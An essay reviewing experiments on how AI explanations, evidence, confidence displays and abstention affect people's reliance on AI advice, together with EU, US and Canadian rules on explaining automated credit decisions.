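When a right answer comes with wrong reasons, people may remember those reasons later. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this with 160 people who learned to tell apart three styles of architecture: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants first classified six buildings alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, then another six alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but for one group the researchers had GPT-4o write explanations that did not match the answer, for example by attributing Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building. Finally, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions.

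| | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

After the AI was removed, people who had seen wrong explanations got about half a building fewer right, out of six, than people who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues count this difference as significant, but its p-value of .085 is above the usual threshold of .05. The difference between people who had seen wrong explanations and people who had seen only the AI's answers was about an eighth of a building and could easily be chance. People who had seen wrong explanations still scored 12 points higher than people who never had the AI, probably because they had seen twelve correctly labelled buildings and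 could learn from the labels alone.

There is more evidence of harm in how people described the styles. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored lower on these descriptions than those who had seen only answers (p = .046). They also scored lower than people without AI, but that difference was not significant.

The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it shows what people retained over minutes, not months. Outside an experiment, people may find it hard to stop believing mistaken reasons when the answers are right, because nothing goes wrong to make them question those reasons. A trainee loan officer could learn from a model's explanations that short employment predicts default, see the model's decisions turn out well, and later apply the mistaken rule to an application the model never handled.

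### Why some studies find no increase in over-reliance

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations improved decisions without a measurable rise in over-reliance. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice, either with or without written reasons, and the advice was correct 75% of the time. The reasons increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

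Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the reasons helped people spot bad advice. The data fit a simple shift towards agreeing with the AI, as did the data from lay people judging moles. The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise, with a margin of error that allows for overriding to have fallen from 40% to about 32% or risen to about 44%.

As another form of transparency, the same experiment also showed some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These participants followed right advice more often but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9% for people who did not see the separate conclusions). Their behaviour changed only when the two conclusions agreed. They were treating agreement as evidence that the AI was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that it was right equally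 often whether or not the conclusions agreed.

In some studies, explanations may not have increased people's reliance on the AI because people hardly read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of which university students would drop out. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction hidden inside one. The 87% figure probably exaggerates how little people read, because everyone tested had already agreed with the AI on that case, and people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Explanations therefore get less attention when the reader agrees with the AI, including when both are wrong.

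The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points on the exam problems, and giving reasons raised it by 2 points in the used-car task. When the AI was wrong about a mole, written reasons harmed lay people's judgments somewhat more than the diagnosis alone did. None of these differences is significant on its own, but all are in the direction of slightly more over-reliance. The LSAT experiment is the clear exception, since participants who saw explanations corrected many more of the AI's mistakes.

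Differences in what readers can check probably explain much of that exception. The students had the full text of each LSAT question, while the high school graduates could not redo the physics. Car buyers fall in between, because they can see the mileage and the photographs but must rely on experience to judge the price. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also links over-reliance to low enjoyment of effortful thinking, a general tendency to trust, limited expertise and lack of time. A study of students paid for each right answer may therefore find less over-reliance than a study of busy staff using the same explanations.

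*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving justifications on this measure requires adding subject-specific information from outside the model.

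## Regulators and the people a decision affects

Someone who cannot check an explanation depends on what the law requires the company to tell her, and on whether anyone with access to the model checks the explanation against it. The most detailed court ruling so far on what a company must disclose arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to this information when a fully automated decision significantly affects them.

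The firm went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told CK was a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, accepted that the firm had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

The firm had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her, and its information showed that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this was false, because the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said that to check the explanation, CK would need her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. She would also need the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court reasoned that without some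 way to check, any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless.

It referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court held that CK has a right to an explanation she can understand of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The complexity of the model does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is short and clear enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

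The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, and CK could not check the short explanation they described. If the firm tells her that one fewer change of address would have got her the contract, she can understand this and act on it, but she can't tell whether it is true.

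She does have other rights that help. She can see the data the firm holds on her and make sure it is correct. She can also obtain the credit profile the phone company really used. If it differs from the result the firm gave her, the firm has to explain how it reached the profile the phone company used.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the judges held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The authority or the court is therefore the only outsider that can compare the explanation with whatever parts of the model stay secret.

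The judgment interprets the law but does not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services firms about the ruling.

### What the AI Act and the credit directive add

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The same court had already interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that an agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the right probably still doesn't apply when an employer reads a model's ranking of candidates and then thinks hard about whom to interview.

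The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. Anyone the decision significantly harms can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive provides its own right to an explanation. From 20 November 2026, the directive's rules entitle a borrower to a clear explanation of her credit assessment and to human review whenever the assessment involved automated processing of her data, even if a person made the final decision.

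The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers should be aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank whose loan officers could not override its AI, like the German one, would have to give somebody that power.

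A person with the power to override a system may not notice when to use it. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment had training, a tutorial and time, and most still missed the faults in the data. A company could meet the requirement on competence by appointing similar people, without catching many more errors.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the oversight duties, so it is less clear whether the delay covers it.

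### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The US duty is narrower than the European one because a lender must name its principal reasons but need not describe how it reached them. In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the sample form's checklist of reasons if that item does not accurately describe why it refused the applicant.

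Neither circular is still in effect. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of withdrawn guidance. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's notice, which calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but directs the bureau not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

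Withdrawing the circulars did not change the law they interpreted, so a lender that gives a false reason is still breaking the rules. The law firm Venable advises clients in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue. But lenders no longer have a plain statement from the regulator of how the rules apply to complex models, and applicants have less reason to expect that anyone will check the reasons they are given. Private lawsuits don't easily make up for this, because an applicant has to suspect that a reason is false before she can sue over it.

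### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

Canada is putting the duty on the institution. In September 2025, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal regulator of banks and insurers, published new rules on models in *Guideline E-23* (2025). The rules take effect on 1 May 2027 and cover all kinds of models, including those a bank buys from another company.

Each institution must decide how explainable a model needs to be, based on factors such as the model's purpose, how independently it acts and how it could affect customers. Reviewers who did not develop the model then check, among other things, whether its outputs are explainable enough for their intended use. The institution must also keep an inventory of its models and their known limitations. It can approve a model despite a weakness if the institution has compensating controls or justifies the decision.

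Some of the requirements address faults that no explanation method would find. For example, institutions should analyse missing values and control how staff fill them in, which might have revealed that somebody had replaced missing ages with 38. A right to an explanation would not have helped, because the age chart accurately described the model.

The guideline gives a refused customer no right to an explanation. It defines model risk as the risk of financial harm to the institution, including through damage to its reputation. Explanations must reach "the appropriate stakeholders", and its definition of a model stakeholder covers people involved in building, using and governing the model. A bank could therefore document its explanations well without showing them to any customer. The regulator added guidance on explainability after institutions asked for more, but the guideline doesn't prescribe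 a test of faithfulness.

### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

A dermatologist and the company that builds her diagnostic system both want correct diagnoses, but a lender and an applicant it has refused have less in common, because a revealing explanation may help the applicant challenge the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are of little use in such disputes. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Each choice can change the explanation, so the lender can pick a convenient one without stating anything false.

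The US rule on principal reasons gives lenders some of this freedom, because they can choose which group to compare an applicant with. Suppose a lender's model awards points for several factors, and a refused applicant scores poorly on two of them.

| | Her points | Average, only just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Card borrowing | 14 | 24 | 30 |

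Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 12 points short on length of employment and 10 short on card borrowing, so a letter with room for one reason gives length of employment. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on employment and 16 short on card borrowing, so the letter gives card borrowing. Both letters would be accurate, but a lender that knows its card data is unreliable might prefer the first comparison because it gives her no reason to ask about her cards.

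Bordt and colleagues show how much ordinary explanation software widens the choice of explanations. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Even when two kinds of model made the same decision about a person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for a case on which they agreed. In a made-up example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all the attribution from one input to the other.

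A reader also could not easily tell that something was wrong. SHAP charts for a model with 96% accuracy looked much like charts for the same kind of model trained on random labels, for one case in a breast cancer dataset.

These experiments used small public datasets and show what a company could do. They are not evidence that lenders choose their methods this way. A lender might use SHAP with its default settings because everybody else does, but an outsider who sees only the explanation can't tell whether that was the reason.

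A law could specify the explanation method and the reference group for each purpose, though the lender would still choose the model. A fixed purpose seems able to give a regulator an objective reason to prefer one plausible method over another, although Bordt and colleagues think no such reason exists. In the income and postcode example, a regulator who wanted to know what the formula contained had good reason to demand the interventional chart. However, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, finds that none is best in all conditions.

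### What would show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose the lender has no such motive and gives the applicant the most faithful explanation it can. She believes she would repay the loan and wants to overturn the refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the explanation still won't give her sufficient grounds.

In one example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances. Even if she is right that this makes no sense in lending, it shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, as most models do. She may conclude that the model is broken, when it could misjudge people who ask for €12,000 and still be right about her request for €10,000. Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of this for LIME, counterfactuals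 and anchors.

Her intuition may also be wrong. The refusal might seem unfair to her because a counterfactual shows that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan, when the difference is that one of them is 17 and the other is 18. The proofs do not cover SHAP, but Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for other explanation methods.

They propose evidence that bears on the decision itself. One source is the disagreement among models that the lender could equally well have used. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, so the same process can produce many models of similar quality that differ about individual people. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is the right decision given her data, 30 of the models are wrong about her. If approval is right, 70 are wrong. Either way,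 a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that refuse, share that approve)

This assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to trust its own model more than the others. If all 100 models refuse her, the minimum is zero, but they could still be wrong because they may share a fault. Training the extra models also costs the lender money. Still, an applicant who learns that 30 of 100 equally good models would have approved her has a better argument than one given a chart of influential factors.

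Wrong data give an applicant a stronger ground for challenging a refusal. If she can show that she has been in her job for nine years, not four months, and the model approves her with the corrected figure, the lender can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's result. To find this out, she needs to see her data and be able to rerun the model with different values. She might also have other relevant evidence, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Lenders' models can rarely take such evidence into account, so somebody has to judge it, and the two sides end up negotiating.

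Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this. That reading goes well beyond what the judges required in CK's case. Their proposal also assumes a lender that wants to get decisions right. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the lender does not want to.

### Explaining a decision or justifying it

Górski makes the more basic complaint that technical explanations are designed for developers' needs, and that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with the law on paper while the customer learns nothing she can use. Before the 2025 judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted that a company need disclose only the overall weights of its factors, even though these might not show what decided a particular person's case.

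Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead. People expect a judge to explain a ruling by giving the relevant facts, the rules, and an argument that connects them, not an account of which neurons fired. A lender should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual terms it applied, in a form that the applicant can dispute.

This would suit many applicants better than a SHAP chart. Górski's evidence that people struggle with such charts comes partly from work with lawyers, who found highlighted passages of text unlike anything they normally used. Less expert readers are unlikely to find them easier. Górski suggests that language models could in principle write the justifications, supported by logical rules. But a justification can be excellent and still have nothing to do with why the model refused somebody. When GPT-4V justified a skin classifier's wrong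 diagnoses, lay readers found its reasons persuasive.

The two demands can be combined. A justification gives the applicant facts and rules she can dispute, while someone with access to the model checks that the decision depended on them. The words "actually applied" in the 2025 judgment point towards this, since they would rule out a justification the company wrote afterwards without regard to the model.

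### What an imperfect explanation can still do

Supporters of a right to an explanation do not need every explanation to be complete. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), some legal scholars derive this right from the right to contest a decision, while the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases it on people's need to speak up for their own interests in an informed way. Critics reply that the right should be heavily revised or given up.

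The best argument for keeping it is that a person often needs very little information to correct a mistake. The applicant whose employer changed its name can spot the error from the words "length of employment" alone. In Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme, this error is one of the few things that should overturn a decision, and she would not have found it from a refusal that gave no reasons.

A false explanation can also contradict what the affected person already knows. CK could not see inside Dun & Bradstreet's model, but the firm's statement that her credit was very good contradicted the refusal, and the contradiction became part of her case. Requiring a company to put its reasons in writing creates a record that someone can later compare with its files.

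These benefits depend on the explanation identifying the real reason for the decision, and an applicant who has read a convincing reason may not ask for the rest of her data. Automatically giving everyone the data used about them would help more people find errors than a better attribution method would, but they would still need the time and skill to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that in India an applicant may be reading in a second language on a basic phone.

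### What an examiner needs to see

Applicants can check the facts but can rarely check the model, so someone who can demand access has to check it. How much an examiner can find out depends on what the company must hand over.

| Access | What an examiner can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Whether they are specific and consistent with one another | Whether they match the model |
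| Submitting test cases | Whether changing a stated factor changes the decision, and how different groups fare | Faults in the training data |
| Code and training data as well | How the company produced its explanations, and what other models it could have trained | Whether approved borrowers repaid |
| Repayment records as well | Whether the risk estimates proved accurate for those borrowers | What refused applicants would have done |

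Bordt and colleagues conclude from the second row that an examiner who can submit test cases should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, using people and measures she chooses. This makes sense for discrimination, because a company is unlikely to choose an explanation that reveals it, while a comparison of approval rates does not depend on the company's choices. The test cases should resemble real applications, because a company can change how its model treats unrealistic ones without affecting any customer.

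The examiner still has a reason to look at the explanations, because applicants act on them and the law requires them to be accurate. If a thousand letters give length of employment as the reason, she can lengthen the employment in those files and see how many refusals become approvals. Few changes would not prove the letters false, since a factor can matter without being enough to reverse a decision, but she could use the results to choose which files to examine next.

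European authorities have much of the necessary power on paper. The GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its work, and binds the authority's staff to secrecy. Under the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems can demand source code if documents and tests have not been enough.

Regulators may not have enough skilled staff to check explanations. In CK's case, the city of Vienna accepted that the firm need disclose nothing more, and the Vienna court then had to appoint an outside expert to work out what the firm should disclose. Bordt and colleagues doubt whether an examiner with limited resources could run all the tests that full access makes possible. In 2020 the browser company Brave counted technical specialists at Europe's national data protection authorities and found that most authorities had ten or fewer, for everything from advertising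 to medical records. That count is old, and it doesn't show how many of those specialists could test a credit model. The Canadian guideline deals with the shortage by requiring each bank to employ people with the skills to manage its models. The regulator can then begin with the bank's own inventory and reviews, but this means relying on reviewers whom the bank pays.

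## Helping readers check for themselves

Even a well-staffed regulator can examine only a sample of decisions, so the person who receives an explanation is often the last one who could catch a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves this person's decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. An account of how the model reached its answer usually doesn't make verification easier, even when it is faithful.

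### A maze and a film review

Suppose an AI system has to work out whether a maze has a way out. If it answers "yes" and draws the route, the reader can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall, even though finding a route may take minutes.

Suppose a system labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the label, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may be faithful, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, as in Fok and Weld's example. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the system was supposed to help with.

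Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments to see when people using an AI system and its explanations did better than either the people or the system alone. The combination did better in all five results where the explanations let people verify the system's answer, and in none of the 21 where they didn't. The other three are unclear because people did just as well with only the system's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, which may have influenced their judgement.

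A later experiment fits their argument. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 gave a verdict, sometimes with highlighted phrases, written reasons or both. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and written reasons made people follow wrong verdicts more often. The trained tutors spent 5.9 seconds on each item with the verdict alone and more than 10 seconds with either kind of explanation.

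Some checks can also confirm an answer but not refute it. If the system's route crosses a wall, the system made a mistake, but the maze may still have a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help, because the reader needs routes to all three to compare.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That account was unfaithful, but anyone who can add can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. An unfaithful explanation doesn't help the refused loan applicant, because she wants to know why the model refused her. She also couldn't use any explanation to verify the prediction that she will default, since one person may default and another with an identical application may repay.

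### When checking is worth the effort

Readers may not check an explanation even when they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

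They tested this with 731 people and mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI system named the exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it drew went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers and made them more accurate. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same route were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation.

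The explanation worked best when it made mistakes obvious. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results support the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice. But people need no special knowledge to check a path through a maze, and few mistakes in real tasks are as easy to see as a path that crosses a wall.

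A simple inequality captures the choice. Checking pays if

chance of an error × chance that checking catches it × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, acting on a wrong answer costs £1,000, and checking an answer takes £20 worth of the reader's time. If checking catches a share *c* of errors, it saves an average of 0.10 × *c* × £1,000 = £100*c* per answer. This is more than the £20 cost only if checking catches more than one error in five.

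For a reader without the relevant knowledge, *c* is close to zero. Someone who can't do the physics may read a solution three times and still miss the mistake. If she catches one error in a hundred, the loss would have to exceed £20,000 before checking was worthwhile. Urging her to be more careful makes her spend more time but does little to raise *c*.

It can even do harm, because a reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may reject more of both. Suppose she rejects one answer in ten at random, and rejecting a right answer also costs £1,000. On average, she saves £10 per answer by rejecting wrong ones but loses 0.9 × 0.1 × £1,000 = £90 by rejecting right ones. She would do better to follow the model every time, provided it is more accurate than she is. Fok and Weld would call that appropriate reliance, because they judge reliance by who could be expected to do better, not by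 how a particular case turned out.

She could also admit that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people admitted this more often when money was at stake. But AI advice made them less willing to admit it, even when the advice was wrong and a correct answer earned them money.

Knowledge raises the catch rate, but even knowledgeable readers miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. With the figures in the example, checking would roughly break even at a catch rate like that of the inexperienced radiologists.

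A good safeguard therefore has to make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Many interface changes only raise or lower both kinds of rejection together. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people with the plainest interface followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, while people with the richest interface followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The gap between right and wrong advice grew by only about one percentage point.

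### Evidence that readers can open

If readers can't judge an answer from their own knowledge, a system could show them the documents it relied on. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click to open two documents that the verdict was based on. Two thirds also got a written explanation that referred to passages in the documents. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

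One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation cited a document containing the original quotation, which said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Readers don't need to know engineering to see that the claim left this out.

People used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. This gap of about 38 points is large compared with those in the used-car experiment, and was almost the same with and without written explanations. But every group had the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap the documents caused. The model was also wrong on half the claims, which may have made some wrong verdicts easy to suspect.

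Other experiments did compare answers with and without sources. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas sources made people more likely to rely on right ones and less likely to accept wrong ones. This may not be because people read the sources. In one such experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, so they may have partly trusted a respectable name. The researchers had also picked sources with accurate information, whereas language models sometimes invent references.

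Making documents easier to open seems to help. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the documents appeared in the same window, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Checking takes time, and the whole session lasted about 30 minutes for eight claims. Explanations also made people less likely to open all the documents, with 55–57% doing so when they had an explanation, compared with 83% when they didn't.

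Evidence is the most promising of these safeguards for readers without specialist knowledge, as long as they can understand the documents, but they may still struggle to judge a document's quality. In a study by Warren and colleagues that hid the sources' names, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A model could also select passages that support a wrong verdict. Palod and colleagues tested giving readers arguments both for and against an answer. This avoids some of that one-sidedness, but the readers had nothing outside the model to check the arguments against.

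### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some readers have the knowledge to check an explanation but don't use it. Designers can make them think before they accept a model's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others were given one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table combines the three forcing designs because their results did not differ significantly.

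| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right ingredient when the system was wrong, a gain of about 19 percentage points, although they still did much worse than people without AI. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed. The system was right on three quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy on those meals from roughly 72%, when they saw the suggestion at once, to 67%.

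That is better than a general loss of trust, which would have cost as much on right answers as it gained on wrong ones. But whether it pays depends on how often the system is wrong:

change in accuracy ≈ 19*p* − 5(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of wrong suggestions. At 25%, as in the experiment, the gain is about one point. At 10%, forcing would lower accuracy by between 2 and 3 points if its effects stayed the same. It would still be worthwhile if wrong suggestions did much more harm than missed right ones.

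Participants knew something about food, since without AI they found the right ingredient about half the time on the difficult meals, compared with 10% for guessing. Someone who can only guess gains little from writing down a guess first, because the guess gives them no good reason to doubt the system. People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist wrong suggestions. On the strictest measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly.

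Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the dermatology experiment, the order in which people saw the AI's answer made almost no difference to their final accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI system's plan for a writing task. The prompts didn't clearly make people more likely to doubt output without errors. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions were the least likely to do so, but none of the differences was significant.

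A more selective approach is to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forcing a pause when a user's trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. This avoids slowing people down on every answer, but it requires a way to estimate how much they trust the system.

### Showing how uncertain the model is

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibrated confidence helps readers decide which answers to check. If checking catches half of all errors and the other terms in the inequality stay the same, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 4%. A reader could then accept answers with at least 96% confidence and check the rest.

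In principle, calibrated confidence scores help even readers who know nothing about the subject to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These readers couldn't find the mistakes themselves, but they could decline to act on answers with low confidence.

Experiments have found less benefit than this suggests. When Buçinca and colleagues added a message about the system's confidence to its explanation, people's decisions did not improve significantly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect. The visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no significant benefit from showing probabilities.

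People respond to confidence figures whether or not the figures are informative. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the model was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A badly calibrated figure can therefore lead readers to reject right answers and accept wrong ones, and a reader who sees only a few answers can't tell that the calibration is bad.

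According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, people are less likely to rely on wrong answers that begin with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. The phrase helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong answers. If a model puts it in front of every answer, it can only make people more suspicious overall.

In January 2026, Lahore University of Management Sciences began a trial with 50 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It tests whether physicians are less likely to accept a model's mistakes when they are reminded of its typical accuracy and shown a colour-coded confidence level for each case.

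### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can also use its uncertainty to withhold answers. Suppose a model would get 10 of 100 questions wrong. If it declines to answer 20 questions, including 6 of those 10, it gives 80 answers with 4 errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the reader benefits without having to know the subject, though she misses 14 right answers. The improvement depends on how well the system picks the questions to decline, and picking at random would leave the error rate at 10% on average.

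Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI system that sometimes withholds advice. In the study, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They gave their own answer before seeing the system's advice. One group always received advice, while the other twice saw the message "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

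| | Always gives advice | Sometimes declines |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts on its own was not. Declining to give advice seems mainly to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience. When their own first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted 57% of it at first and 41% later. Experts whose system sometimes declined went from accepting 61% to accepting 67%, and they also reported less mental effort.

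These figures don't measure how well people catch errors, because the advice was always correct. Self-rated experts who accepted more of it gave more accurate answers, but if the system had made mistakes, they could also have accepted more wrong advice. The system also withheld advice at random, although the instructions said that it gave advice when this was likely to be useful. The experiment therefore measures people's reaction to silence separately from any improvement in the advice. For people with little knowledge, the main benefit of a system that sometimes withholds advice would have to come from that improvement.

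People's belief in their own expertise affected the result, but their actual accuracy did not. So a company that lets users choose how often a system gives advice may be responding more to their confidence than to their ability.

### Explaining the model back

A company could ask readers to explain a model, or predict its outputs, before they rely on it. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment with SHAP charts, such exercises made some people less sure that they understood the model. No experiment seems to have tested whether either exercise makes people better at rejecting a model's wrong answers.

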